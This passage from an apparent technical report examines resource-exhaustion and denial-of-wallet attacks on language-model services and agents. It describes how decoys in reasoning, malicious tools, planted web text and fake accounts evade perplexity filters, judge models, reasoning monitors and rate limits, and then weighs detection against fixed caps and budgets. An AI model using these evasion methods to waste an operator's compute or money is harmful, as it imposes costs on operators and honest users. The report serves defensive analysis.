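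Three of these attacks would put a coding run among the heaviest tenth, but not far above the 90th percentile. The 200-call run and the malicious tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* would stand out more. With the malicious tool, each response is longer than 99% of honest ones, but the run has only about six tool calls, a normal number, so a monitor that only counted calls would miss it.

Whether a run of 200 requests looks unusual also depends on the unit of measurement. On Zheng's platform, 200 requests would not put a session in the top 1%, because a session can include many tasks. The same run would be extreme for a single task that a person started, where the 99th percentile was 39 requests. But even an alarm set at the 99th percentile flags one honest run in a hundred, and honest runs probably far outnumber attacks.

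Most of the attacks in the table were on agents doing other kinds of work. OverServe's agents normally made about five calls on business tasks, so 40 calls would be highly unusual at a company that ran only such tasks.

### Narrow services and general ones

A shop's support bot might normally answer in a few hundred tokens, so its operator could reasonably treat a 10,000-token response as a fault or an attack. The provider of the underlying model can't apply the same rule to all its customers.

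The share of input that comes from the cache varies widely among legitimate applications. Chang and colleagues measured up to 99% for Claude Code and 1% or less for a research agent that rebuilds its prompt at each step. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, estimated that Open Deep Research, which averages 39.5 model calls per task, could reuse only 20% of its input even with unlimited cache space, because it spreads its calls across many short, separate contexts. A low share might be a sign of trouble in a coding agent, but it is normal for this kind of research tool.

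Use can also vary widely within one product. About 8% of Copilot's users only asked questions, using a median of 23,000 tokens per turn. Another 9% left the agent to work through long tasks, using a median of 1.1 million. A limit suited to the first group would stop the second almost immediately, but a limit suited to the second would let an attacker use nearly 50 times as many tokens as a typical user in the first.

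An operator can reduce this problem by comparing customers with their own past behaviour. In the traffic to one of Alibaba's models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Xiang and colleagues found that the largest clients differed widely, but each one's typical lengths and burstiness stayed fairly stable over two days, even as its request rate rose and fell. A sudden change in one client's output length is therefore better evidence of an attack than a difference from the average client. But a new client has no history, and an existing client's output may change for a legitimate reason, such as a product launch.

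A client may also be an application with thousands of users of its own. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 500 tokens and an attacker starts sending requests that each produce 32,000. If these make up 0.5% of the chatbot's requests, the average answer grows to about 658 tokens, an increase of 32%. Xiang and colleagues found that the average output across a model's traffic could vary by as much as 46% over a day, so a provider that allowed for that much variation would not notice the attack. The chatbot's operator can find the attack more easily because they can see which visitor sent each request.

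### Identical requests with different intentions

Suppose two people upload the same long contract and ask a model to analyse every clause. One needs the analysis, while the other wants to run up the operator's bill and will discard the analysis. If they use similar accounts and the same settings, the server receives the same tokens and does the same work. No detector that examines only the request and the response can tell the two people apart.

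More generally, what a detector can learn from an observation x depends on how common x is in each kind of traffic:

odds of an attack after seeing x = odds before × a(x) ÷ h(x)

Here a(x) is the share of attack traffic in which x appears, and h(x) is the share of honest traffic in which it appears. If attackers copied the full mix of honest requests, the two shares would be equal for every x, and no observation would change the odds. Copying the mix would also limit the damage, because attack requests would cost no more on average than honest ones.

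Attackers can do more damage by copying only the heaviest users. On Zheng's platform, a session in the top 5% made about 24 times as many requests as the average session in the other 95%. If every attack session fell in the top 5%, finding a session there would multiply the odds that it was an attack by 20 (1 ÷ 0.05). But if attacks are rare, most sessions in that group would still be legitimate.

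A large attack of this kind would increase the number of heavy sessions, so an operator might notice a change without knowing which accounts caused it. But Xiang and colleagues attribute most shifts in overall traffic to a few large clients changing how much they use the service, so a single new customer could have the same effect.

Knowing what the sender does with the answer would help more, but an API provider rarely has that information. An application might record whether a customer opens or downloads a report, but an unread answer is weak evidence of an attack. Software tests routinely discard the text they generate, and a scheduled job may keep producing a weekly summary long after everyone has stopped reading it.

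Planted text makes an attack even harder to distinguish from legitimate use, because the person who sends the request does want the answer. The attacker is someone else who may never contact the service, so investigating the sender would not reveal the attack.

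## How detectors work and how often they fail

Detectors rely on measurable differences between attacks and honest traffic, such as odd wording, repetition or a sudden rise in spending. Most attacks in the literature show some difference of this kind, but no detector can distinguish between two identical requests sent for different reasons. Two rates measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest requests it flags.

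### Unusual wording

A perplexity filter runs a small language model over the incoming text to measure how predictable the text is. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) · Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the small model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any text above a set threshold. It is cheap because the small model reads the text once and generates nothing.

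*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compared such a filter with a language-model judge and with its own system. It reported F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real). A perfect detector scores 100.

| Attack | Wording | Perplexity filter | Language-model judge | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-GOAL | Nonsense | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |
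| GCG-DoS | Nonsense | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Partly nonsense | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| AutoDoS | Fluent English | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |

The filter did well until the attack used fluent English. Its F1 score on the AutoDoS prompts was 36.5, which means it caught only 22% of them if it raised no false alarms.

A perplexity filter also fails on the malicious tool in *Beyond Max Tokens*. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the descriptions of legitimate tools, which was 59 with a small Llama model. The attack's text scored about 13, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also reject some legitimate tools. The plain requests that Feiglin and colleagues tested contain no optimised text for this kind of filter to detect.

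### Predicted length

A provider could instead estimate a response's length before generating it. The length predictor that Liu and colleagues built to train ReasoningBomb would suit this purpose, and a provider has better access to its model's internal state than an attacker does. The server already computes that state during prefill, so the prediction would add well under a millisecond.

The network picked the longer-running of two new puzzles only 71% of the time. Liu and colleagues excluded puzzles that reached their 16,384-token cap from this test, although a provider would most want to catch those. Even a perfect predictor would flag contest problems from honest users, because it predicts how long a problem will run and can't detect the sender's intent.

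### A second model as judge

A language model can judge whether a request seems meant to waste computation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for this alongside a perplexity filter, and flagged a prompt if either test was positive. They also had GPT-4o check the first 2,000 tokens of each response from the target model, Qwen3-32B, because waiting for the full response would let the attack use up the computation first.

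| Prompts | Flagged on input | Flagged on output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, honest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, honest | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| OverThink | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Puzzles from untrained Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Puzzles from untrained Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
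| ReasoningBomb, 512-token version | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The combined checks also missed at least 97% of the puzzles from Qwen3-8B, the model ReasoningBomb started from, so ReasoningBomb's training can't be the main reason the checks missed its prompts. People often send puzzles to language models, so a judge has little basis for flagging one.

The output check flagged 1.3% of the attack responses and 1.1% of the honest AIME responses. By the odds formula in the previous section, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.2. That figure is very uncertain because the 1.1% is probably one response out of 90 (AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times).

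SHIELD tries to improve the judge by giving it examples. It first compares each prompt with a database of known attack prompts and rejects close matches. It then searches the prompt for known attack strings, and finally has a language model judge the prompt with the most similar known attacks as context. If an attack gets through and causes a very long response, another part of the system finds the passage responsible and adds it to the database. SHIELD also rewrites the judge's instructions automatically, which raised its F1 on EOGen by about 30 points.

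SHIELD had the best F1 score on three of the four attacks, and the perplexity filter narrowly beat it on EOGen. A high F1 score doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If half the prompts in a test are attacks and a detector catches them all, an F1 of 99.6 means a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Sivaroopan and colleagues chose a similarity threshold for the first stage that produced no false positives among 100 validation prompts, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be around 3%.

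The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that catching an attack early avoids the slow third stage. But legitimate prompts must pass all three stages before reaching the model, which adds about 1.8 seconds to every request if the stages run in sequence. Without these checks, a lightly loaded server might begin its answer in a tenth of a second.

A judge also costs money. With 800 tokens of instructions, a 200-token prompt and a 20-token verdict, each check costs $0.0055 at the illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which adds 41% to the cost of an ordinary request. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the same check would cost about a hundredth of a cent, though a small model may judge less well. An attacker can also inflate the cost of the monitoring model, so Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest giving it a tight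 token limit and treating any prompt that exhausts the limit as suspicious.

### Repetition and length during generation

Once the model starts generating, a server can check for loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes RecurrentDetector, which looks for repeating patterns in the model's internal activity and stops the response when it finds them. The survey reports an accuracy of 95.24%, a false-positive rate of 2.59% and a delay of 0.36 milliseconds.

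Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A repetition check is a sensible choice against attacks like LoopLLM, but it misses requests for thousands of different list items and reasoning that keeps trying new approaches.

A length threshold flags any long response, whatever the cause, so its usefulness depends on how long responses to honest users usually are. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) tested two length-based detectors on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and they flagged 69% and 80% of the responses to honest requests. A shop's support bot could use the same thresholds with far fewer false alarms.

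### Monitoring the reasoning

An OverThink decoy shows up in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that a small model or a simple rule could monitor the reasoning. They caution that some prompts make the reasoning more cryptic, and they left the effect on detection for later work.

Aziz and Kibria built a monitor of this kind. RecurGuard divides the reasoning into 64-word pieces and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its most useful signal is

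progress = similarity to the user's question − highest similarity to any earlier piece

A low value means the model has strayed from the question and is repeating itself. RecurGuard also measures how often a piece resembles recent ones and whether the reasoning still covers anything new. It stops the response if all three signals look abnormal for three pieces in a row.

On a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the three-signal detector caught 99 of 100 OverThink attacks and 46 of 50 ExtendAttack prompts. It flagged none of the legitimate SQuAD questions and almost none of the legitimate programming, maths and summarising tasks. The progress signal alone did equally well on OverThink, with no false positives, so the other two signals added little in that test.

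These are the best results for any detector of reasoning attacks described here, but they come from attacks that give the model something to do besides answering the question. In ReasoningBomb, the puzzle is itself the question, so the model's reasoning would stay on the subject and the progress signal would probably look much more normal.

### Monitoring agents and their tools

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues tested three monitors. For the first, the model judged whether its own behaviour was suspicious enough to abort. The other two, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, are models built to recognise unsafe content, and they read the whole record of each run. Each monitor flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

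All three detectors often flagged the OverThink attack, whose decoy is unrelated to the task. The malicious tool instead presents its extra work as a required part of the procedure, so nothing prompts the agent to stop. Its text is also harmless, so a model that checks for dangerous content finds nothing to flag, even if the run is expensive.

A guard model's results also depend on which text it checks. Aziz and Kibria found that a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed the OverThink attack when it checked only the input.

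Defenders can also inspect a tool before letting an agent use it. Yu and colleagues ran nine checks on 22 tools made for OverServe, the attack that keeps an agent checking on an unfinished operation.

| Check | Tools flagged, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Four automated scanners and a language-model review | 0 each |
| Repeat-cue, a research detector | 0 |
| Connor, which examines a tool's behaviour | 1 |
| DCI, which compares a tool's description with its code | 3 |
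| "No fixed point", a research detector | 6 |

Together, the detectors found at most ten of the 22 tools, and fewer if any two flagged the same one. The clean result from the language-model review is weak evidence, because OverServe uses a similar review while building its tools and favours those that pass. The other detectors missed tools because the waste comes from combining a tool with a particular request and an unfinished operation, which a scanner can't detect by examining the tool alone. Yu and colleagues also tested tools from two earlier attacks, one of them LoopTrap. Source-code review and Connor caught all of these, but there were only two from each attack.

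A program that runs an agent can also track how fast the model's input grows. *Persistent Billable State* tests an alarm that compares the number of input tokens in each model call with the number in the previous call. At its moderate setting, the alarm goes off if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens in one step. It also goes off if the growth exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the first call's input.

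The alarm flagged two of 1,050 honest runs, or 0.19%. Its decision takes 3.3 microseconds. In replays of 41 recorded attacks, it was the main early detector, usually acting on the second or third call, after about 4% of the attack's cost. These attacks returned padded tool results, which the alarm is well suited to detect. It would miss OverServe's short status messages. An honest coding agent that reads one very large file could also set it off, so the false alarm rate for that kind of work may be higher than 0.19%.

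### Spending and usage by account

A detector can look for a sudden change in an account's usage without examining the content of requests. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* documents a commercial rule that does this, using the audit logs of a company's Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account to raise an alert when a model receives a spike in requests. The rule has a 30-day training period, a 14-day activation period and a ten-minute test window. It is rated low severity, with one variation rated medium.

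The rule is well suited to detecting key theft on the scale of the Jet Night case, which would look like a spike at almost any company. Reading logs costs little and adds no delay to requests. But because of the 14-day activation period, a newly connected account would probably have no protection at first.

A rule that counts requests can miss sponge attacks, which are designed to need few of them. Li and colleagues ran ThinkTrap at rates far below the ten requests per minute that many services allow, and a decoy planted in a web page may add no requests at all. An alarm on tokens or spending is much more likely to detect a few very long answers, though normal daily variation can still hide them.

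Miao and colleagues recommend that operators also monitor the number of simultaneous requests, the time to first token and how fast the server generates tokens. These metrics show when the server is under strain but not which account is responsible. They can also look almost normal during an attack if the server has memory to spare.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that already existed when the researchers built or chose the detector. A real attacker who notices that requests are failing can change them.

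Aziz and Kibria tested RecurGuard against attackers who know its general design but can't see its calculations. OverThink normally made the model produce 22.8 times as many tokens. When its decoy was closely tied to the user's task, the attack evaded both RecurGuard and a companion monitor that checks the final answer, but it multiplied output by only 2.2. The model tended to reach an answer instead of looping. A decoy that shared only the question's general topic did more damage. Both monitors missed it about half the time, and it multiplied output by 11.9. Length thresholds could still catch it, but they flag most legitimate programming work.

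*Persistent Billable State* includes seven synthetic attack records, most of them designed to stay below the growth alarm's known threshold. The alarm missed those, so fixed limits on tokens, tool calls or spending had to stop them. An attacker who adapts to a growth alarm has to add tokens more slowly, which limits the damage per step but allows a longer run.

Sivaroopan and colleagues didn't test SHIELD against an attacker who adapts to it, and they describe that problem as open. SHIELD's database of known attacks is most useful against attackers who reuse their prompts. Liu and colleagues rewarded ReasoningBomb for varying its prompts, which cut the average similarity between them from 0.99 to 0.54, on a scale where identical prompts score 1. SHIELD's first stage rejects prompts whose similarity to a known attack is above 0.6. The two papers may measure similarity differently, but many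 of ReasoningBomb's prompts could plausibly fall below that threshold. An attack that isn't in the database may also have to succeed once before SHIELD can recognise it.

Attackers can exploit false positives too. Feiglin and colleagues cite research in which an attacker made a model's safety filter block legitimate requests. An attacker could do the same with a sponge detector that suspends accounts, for instance by planting text that makes a customer's agent look hostile.

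### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The two-week sample of agent traffic in the previous section has 948,400 sessions, so about 95 of them would be hostile. The detector would catch about 85 of those but also flag about 9,480 honest sessions, so fewer than 1% of the sessions it flagged would be hostile.

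If b is the share of sessions that are hostile, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = b · r ÷ (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch nine or ten more attacks but would not reduce the number of false alarms. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 113 staff hours a day.

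The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time. Recall is 90% throughout.

| Situation | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1% | 85 | 9,480 | 0.9% |
| A narrow service with predictable use | 0.01% | 85 | 95 | 47% |
| Only the most expensive 5% of sessions | 1% | 85 | 470 | 15% |
| The same 5%, harder to tell from attacks | 10% | 85 | 4,730 | 1.8% |
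| A campaign, with 1 session in 100 hostile | 1% | 8,540 | 9,390 | 48% |

The second row assumes the same number of sessions on a service such as a support bot, where normal answers are short and anything unusual stands out. The third row covers only the most expensive 5% of sessions and assumes that every attack is among them, so one in 500 of these sessions is hostile. Ignoring cheaper sessions helps because an attack has to be expensive to do much harm. But the honest sessions in the expensive group also look the most like attacks, so the detector would probably make more mistakes there. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, most of the improvement would disappear.

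A detector that checks every request is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer session. If each request from an honest customer has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 2% in a session of two requests, 53% in a session of 76, and 92% in a session of 250. Real errors aren't fully independent, so these figures are probably too high, but the honest customers who use the API most would still see the most false alarms.

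At the original rate of attacks, half the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.009%, or one honest session in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 33,000 honest sessions without a false alarm. The growth alarm was tested on only 1,050 honest runs, and its measured false-positive rate of 0.19% would produce about 1,800 false alarms in this traffic, so only 5% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every attack.

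Whether such alarms are worth acting on depends on the response. If stopping a hostile session saves $2, blocking every flagged session in the first row saves money only if interrupting an honest customer costs less than 1.8 cents. In the third row, the limit is 36 cents. Few businesses would put the cost of interrupting a customer that low, so these alarms are better used to request verification or reduce an account's allowance than to end the session.

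### When the alarm arrives

An alarm can prevent only the spending that comes after it. At the illustrative prices, a response of 32,000 tokens costs $0.80. RecurGuard raises an alarm only after three abnormal pieces in a row, and the first piece can't count because there is no earlier text to compare it with. The alarm comes after at least 256 words, or about 340 tokens, which cost nearly a cent. If a judge reads the first 2,000 tokens, the output has already cost five cents. Checking the finished response saves nothing on that request but may stop the next one.

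The companies that pay for the tokens often can't use the faster checks, because many commercial APIs hide the model's reasoning or return only a summary of it. In Aziz and Kibria's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned summaries, which make RecurGuard less sensitive, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned nothing for it to read. Their fallback compares the finished answer with the question. It can mistake a legitimate summary of an article for an attack, because the summary resembles the article more than the short instruction that asked for it.

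The provider can read the hidden reasoning as the model generates it, but under metered billing the customer pays for those tokens and may see only a pause, then an answer and a token count. A cap on the response doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

Account-level alarms are slower still. Google reported spending of $100,000 a day in some cases of key theft. At that rate, an intruder spends about $690 in ten minutes and $4,200 in an hour. If billing records arrive six hours late, an alarm based on them goes off after $25,000 of charges, and the spending continues until someone revokes the key.

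## Limits that do not depend on detection

An enforced limit doesn't have to distinguish attacks from honest use, so it cannot misclassify a request. If a server stops every response at 4,096 tokens, a sponge attack cannot force a longer one, whether the prompt is nonsense, a puzzle or a planted decoy. The limit also cuts off honest users who need longer responses, but an operator can estimate how many there are from ordinary traffic.

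Gu and colleagues argue in their survey for limits that do not depend on detection. Many attacks that look different increase some countable unit of work, such as tokens or reasoning steps, so a system can cap that unit without recognising each attack. The cap has to apply to the work entering an expensive stage rather than the results leaving it, because an application that generates 30,000 tokens and shows the user only the first 1,000 still pays for all 30,000.

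The survey also warns that caps can make a service less useful and less fair. *Big Bird* (2025) describes the same problem with privacy budgets, which limit how much websites can learn about a browser's user. A fixed limit on requests either blocks legitimate activity or "must be set so loosely that attackers operate beneath it". An attacker who stays under a limit can still do damage, but the operator can calculate the maximum cost.

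### Output caps

Because the lengths of honest answers from most non-reasoning models roughly follow an exponential distribution, an operator can estimate how many of them an output cap will cut off. If the average is m tokens, the share longer than a cap of C tokens is

share cut off = e^(−C ÷ m)

The table assumes an average of 500 tokens and an output price of $25 per million.

| Output cap | Honest answers cut off | Highest possible amplification | Output cost of one capped response |
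|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 2.3 | $0.025 |
| 2,500 | 0.7% | 5.0 | $0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.005% | 10 | $0.125 |
| 32,000 | Almost none | 64 | $0.80 |

Lowering the output cap from 32,000 tokens to 5,000 reduces the maximum loss per response by 84% and affects almost no answers to legitimate requests. Coding agents are harder to cap. In the Claude Code records described earlier, a cap at 26 times the median length would still have cut off 1% of responses.

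An output cap limits the length of each response, not the number of responses. An attacker facing a cap of 4,096 tokens can still get 32,768 tokens by sending eight requests instead of one, at the small extra cost of sending the prompt eight times. An honest user whose report is cut off may ask the model to continue or start again, so a low cap can increase spending on legitimate work.

Asking the model to be brief makes an early stop more likely and may lower the average bill, but only the cap on output length sets a maximum. The model can still write at length despite the instruction, as GPT-5 did in the BenchOverflow tests.

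### Reasoning budgets

A reasoning budget caps the number of tokens a model generates before its answer, while a low reasoning-effort setting imposes no cap. The program running the model can enforce a budget by ending the reasoning phase and making the model answer from its reasoning so far.

A suitable budget depends on the service. For questions about short passages, where OpenAI's o1 normally needed about 160 reasoning tokens, a budget of 2,000 would be ample and would limit the reasoning cost of an OverThink decoy to five cents. The same budget would be too small for a maths tutor, since contest problems typically need several times as many tokens.

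A budget can also turn an attack that raises costs into one that damages the answer. If the model works on the decoy first, it may have no reasoning tokens left for the user's question. When reasoning and answer share one output cap, the response may end before the answer begins, and the user pays for the full cap but gets no answer.

### Budgets for an agent's run

An agent needs a limit on the whole run because the output cap resets at each step. A step limit is easy to enforce but does not fix the cost of each step. With a cap of 16,384 tokens per response, 40 steps allow 655,360 output tokens, which cost $16.38 at the illustrative price, not counting input. A token budget limits total usage however long the steps are, provided that it counts the transcript the model rereads at each step.

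Cached input costs much less than new input, so a simple token count is a misleading measure of spending. A budget in dollars accounts for the difference.

Both kinds of limit interrupt legitimate work. In the coding records described earlier, a limit of 40 tool calls would stop between 1% and 10% of legitimate runs. A budget of $178 would stop about 1% of legitimate sessions, but would still let a trapped agent spend 292 times the median session's cost.

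Stopping a run wastes the money already spent on it, unless the agent has saved its progress. The agent can instead pause and ask for a larger budget, but an overnight job may then wait until morning for someone to approve the increase.

Agents that start other agents need a shared budget. If a parent agent has $5 and gives each of ten helpers a separate $5 budget, the group can spend $55. Dividing the parent's remaining budget among the helpers keeps the total at $5. The same rule has to apply to messages between agents, or agents that message each other in a loop can get a new budget with every message.

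### Tokens per minute and per day

Account limits cover all of a customer's requests, however the customer divides them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. In the lowest standard tier, the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 are 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens per minute. If each answer were 32,000 tokens long, the request limit alone would permit 128 million output tokens a minute, while the output limit would allow only about three answers a minute.

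Anthropic enforces these limits with a token bucket, a standard method in which an account has an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. The "tokens" in the name are units of permission and can stand for requests or text. If the bucket holds B units and refills at R units per second, an account can use at most

usage in W seconds ≤ B + R · W

A per-minute limit can still allow a large bill. The table shows the maximum charge for Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, excluding cached input.

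| Tier | New input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Maximum charge per minute | Monthly spending cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 100,000 | $8 | $500 | 63 minutes |
| Build | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $24 | $1,000 | 42 minutes |
| Scale | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $64 | $200,000 | 52 hours |

An account that had been quiet would take longer, because Anthropic can also limit how quickly usage grows. This "ramp limit" is the account's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, and it can rise by one step each minute. It slows a thief who suddenly starts using a stolen key, but it can also reject legitimate requests when a company launches a product or starts a large scheduled job.

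Most models have their own rate limits, so someone with a stolen key could spend faster by using several models at once. Input read from the cache also doesn't count toward the limits. In the earlier example of a 200-step agent run, only about 350,000 of the 35.8 million input tokens would count.

A daily token budget covers much of the gap between per-minute and monthly limits. At the Start tier's limit, an account could generate 144 million output tokens in a day, while an operator might reasonably allow a free user 50,000. A student with an unusually long assignment or an office whose staff share one account would use up that daily budget sooner than most users.

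### Many accounts

A limit on each account says nothing about how many accounts an attacker can open. The most that all of them can spend in a day is

exposure = accounts × daily budget per account × price per token

A daily budget of 50,000 output tokens per account, at $25 per million, limits the output bill to $1.25 per account per day. An attacker with 10,000 fake accounts could still cost a company that buys tokens from a provider $12,500 a day, or $375,000 over 30 days. A provider running its own models would probably lose less.

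By the same formula, halving the budget halves the exposure, but it also affects every honest free user. Making accounts harder to open reduces the number an attacker can afford. If each fake account costs 50 cents, an attacker pays $5,000 for 10,000 of them, but the victim loses more than that on the first day. Replacing the daily allowance with a one-time trial of 50,000 tokens limits the total loss to $12,500, but honest users have to pay or leave once the trial runs out.

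Anthropic starts some new organisations on lower limits and raises them as their usage history grows. An attacker then has to run many accounts at a modest rate for some time before each becomes useful. Limits that apply to a whole organisation also prevent a customer from getting more capacity by creating more API keys.

### A global limit in Bounded Escalation

The remaining option is a combined limit on all accounts. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) tests one as part of a defence called Bounded Escalation. The test uses the image-classification system described earlier, in which an attacker makes devices send almost every image to a shared cloud model.

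Bounded Escalation gives each identity a token bucket, reserves some places in the cloud queue for signed-in users and serves those users first. A version with a global limit adds a bucket shared by all anonymous users. When the cloud rejects an image, the device uses its own less accurate answer.

The simulation had 25 honest users, 12 of them signed in, and 25 attackers. Each attacker split its traffic among ten identities, so each identity sent about 0.1 cloud requests per second, well below its limit of 0.69. The combined limits of the attackers' 250 identities allowed more than 170 requests per second, but the server could handle only 36.5. The table gives 99th-percentile response times for honest requests that the cloud accepted.

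| Defence | Signed-in users | All honest users | Honest anonymous requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per identity only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for signed-in users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation, no global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-identity limit cut the delay for signed-in users to 252 milliseconds when each attacker used a single identity, but it had almost no effect once the attackers split their traffic across identities. The global limit restored fast responses for everyone whose requests got through, but more than half of the anonymous requests from honest users did not get through.

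Simple arithmetic explains the rejections. Honest anonymous users sent about six cloud requests per second and attackers sent 25, while the global bucket admitted 14.95. If the bucket treats all anonymous requests alike, then

share rejected = 1 − global limit ÷ (honest demand + hostile demand)

This formula predicts a rejection rate of about 52%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Attackers still received 59% of the cloud's work, down from 69%. The formula predicts that 73% of honest anonymous requests would have failed if the attackers had doubled their traffic.

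Raising the global limit to 32 requests per second cut rejections to about 3%, but the 99th-percentile response time returned to roughly 1,550 milliseconds. With the limit lowered to eight, 74% of requests were rejected. *GateDrain* also found that a global bucket alone, without priority or individual limits, gave similar results at the original setting. Those additions mainly helped signed-in users, whose responses stayed fast even when the global limit was loose.

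These response times come from simulated queues in which the server processes one image at a time, so they don't carry over to a language model, though the arithmetic still applies. If 10,000 fake accounts request $12,500 of tokens a day, honest free users request $250 and the operator allows $2,000 in total, about 84% of honest demand goes unmet. An operator can protect paying customers by giving them a separate budget, but a free service has no paying customers to protect.

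### Fair scheduling

A server can also share its capacity among clients without setting a fixed limit for each. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a limit on requests per minute restricts busy clients even when the hardware is idle. It proposes the Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler that instead sets which client's request is served next.

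The scheduler keeps a running total of each client's tokens, usually weighting output tokens more heavily than input tokens. When space becomes available, it picks the waiting request from the client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model generates tokens, so it doesn't need to predict the length of an answer. A client that returns after a quiet period starts at the lowest total among active clients, so it can't save up credit for a later burst.

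If two clients both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference in the service they receive is at most

2 × max(w_in · L_in, w_out · M)

where w_in and w_out are the weights, L_in is the longest permitted input and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. Suppose output has twice the weight of input, M is 10,000 and no input is longer than that. The difference then never exceeds 40,000 weighted units, or 20,000 output tokens, whether the period lasts a minute or a week. Sheng and colleagues also proved that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this difference if it keeps the hardware busy and never interrupts a running request.

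This protects honest clients from one who sends very long requests, but each account gets its own share, so an attacker can get more of the server by opening more accounts. If ten honest clients and one attacker all have requests waiting, the attacker gets about a tenth of the server with one account and 90% with 90 accounts. The guaranteed maximum wait for a client that sends only occasional requests also grows with the number of clients.

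Fair scheduling doesn't limit the bill either. It gives unused capacity to anyone who requests it, so an attacker can keep an otherwise idle server fully occupied. This may cost nothing extra on rented hardware, but if the service adds servers automatically, the operator pays for them.

Requests with equal token counts can also use different amounts of hardware resources. *Equinox* (2025) criticises the Virtual Token Counter for not accounting for this, and keeps separate counters for users' experience and for resource use. The criticism applies mostly to the simple version, since Sheng and colleagues allow any cost function that rises with the number of tokens. Memory is a harder problem because the basic scheduler never interrupts a running request, so a long one keeps its KV cache until it finishes. Wang and colleagues argue that standard scheduling policies can't easily resolve an attack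 that fills this memory.

### PD3F and soft caps

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine scheduling with an output limit that depends on the user's past behaviour. Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score, and the server gives priority to users with high scores. A request lowers the score if its running time, processor use, memory and length look unlike those of honest requests. The limit for each user is

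limit = minimum + (score ÷ starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The minimum token limit is twice the average output length. If the average is 500 tokens and the system-wide maximum is 16,384, the limit is 16,384 tokens for a new user, 8,692 for a user at half the starting score, and 1,000 for a user at zero. When an answer reaches the user's limit, the server raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token instead of cutting the answer off. This gives the model a chance to finish, but only the system-wide maximum guarantees that generation stops.

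In tests on six open models with simulated users, PD3F completed more than four times as many legitimate requests per unit of time as a first-come-first-served server in most attack scenarios. The largest gain was nearly 500%. Gains in total throughput, which includes the attacker's requests, ranged from 23% on the largest Qwen model to 160% on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack, which holds for most of the models. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the same legitimate workload took 67% longer under PD3F than under first-come-first-served scheduling.

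PD3F still relies on detection, because its scores depend on judging which requests look hostile. It caught at least 90% of the attacks on every model tested, but those attacks were all of three known types. A new account starts with the full limit, so an attacker who can open accounts cheaply could discard each one when its score falls. A hard global limit would still be needed to cap the total cost.

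### Prepaid credit and charging by use

Prepaid credit limits a customer's loss to the balance, unless the account tops itself up automatically. It also protects the provider from customers who run up a bill on a card that later fails. Small developers bear most of the inconvenience, since they must pay in advance and their service stops when the balance runs out.

The program that checks the balance has to allow for requests already in progress. If it only checks that some money remains, 100 simultaneous requests could start on the last dollar and generate 32,000 tokens each, at a total cost of $80. The program can prevent this by reserving each request's maximum cost before it starts and refunding the unused part afterward. With this method, a very high output cap ties up a lot of credit even when the answers are short.

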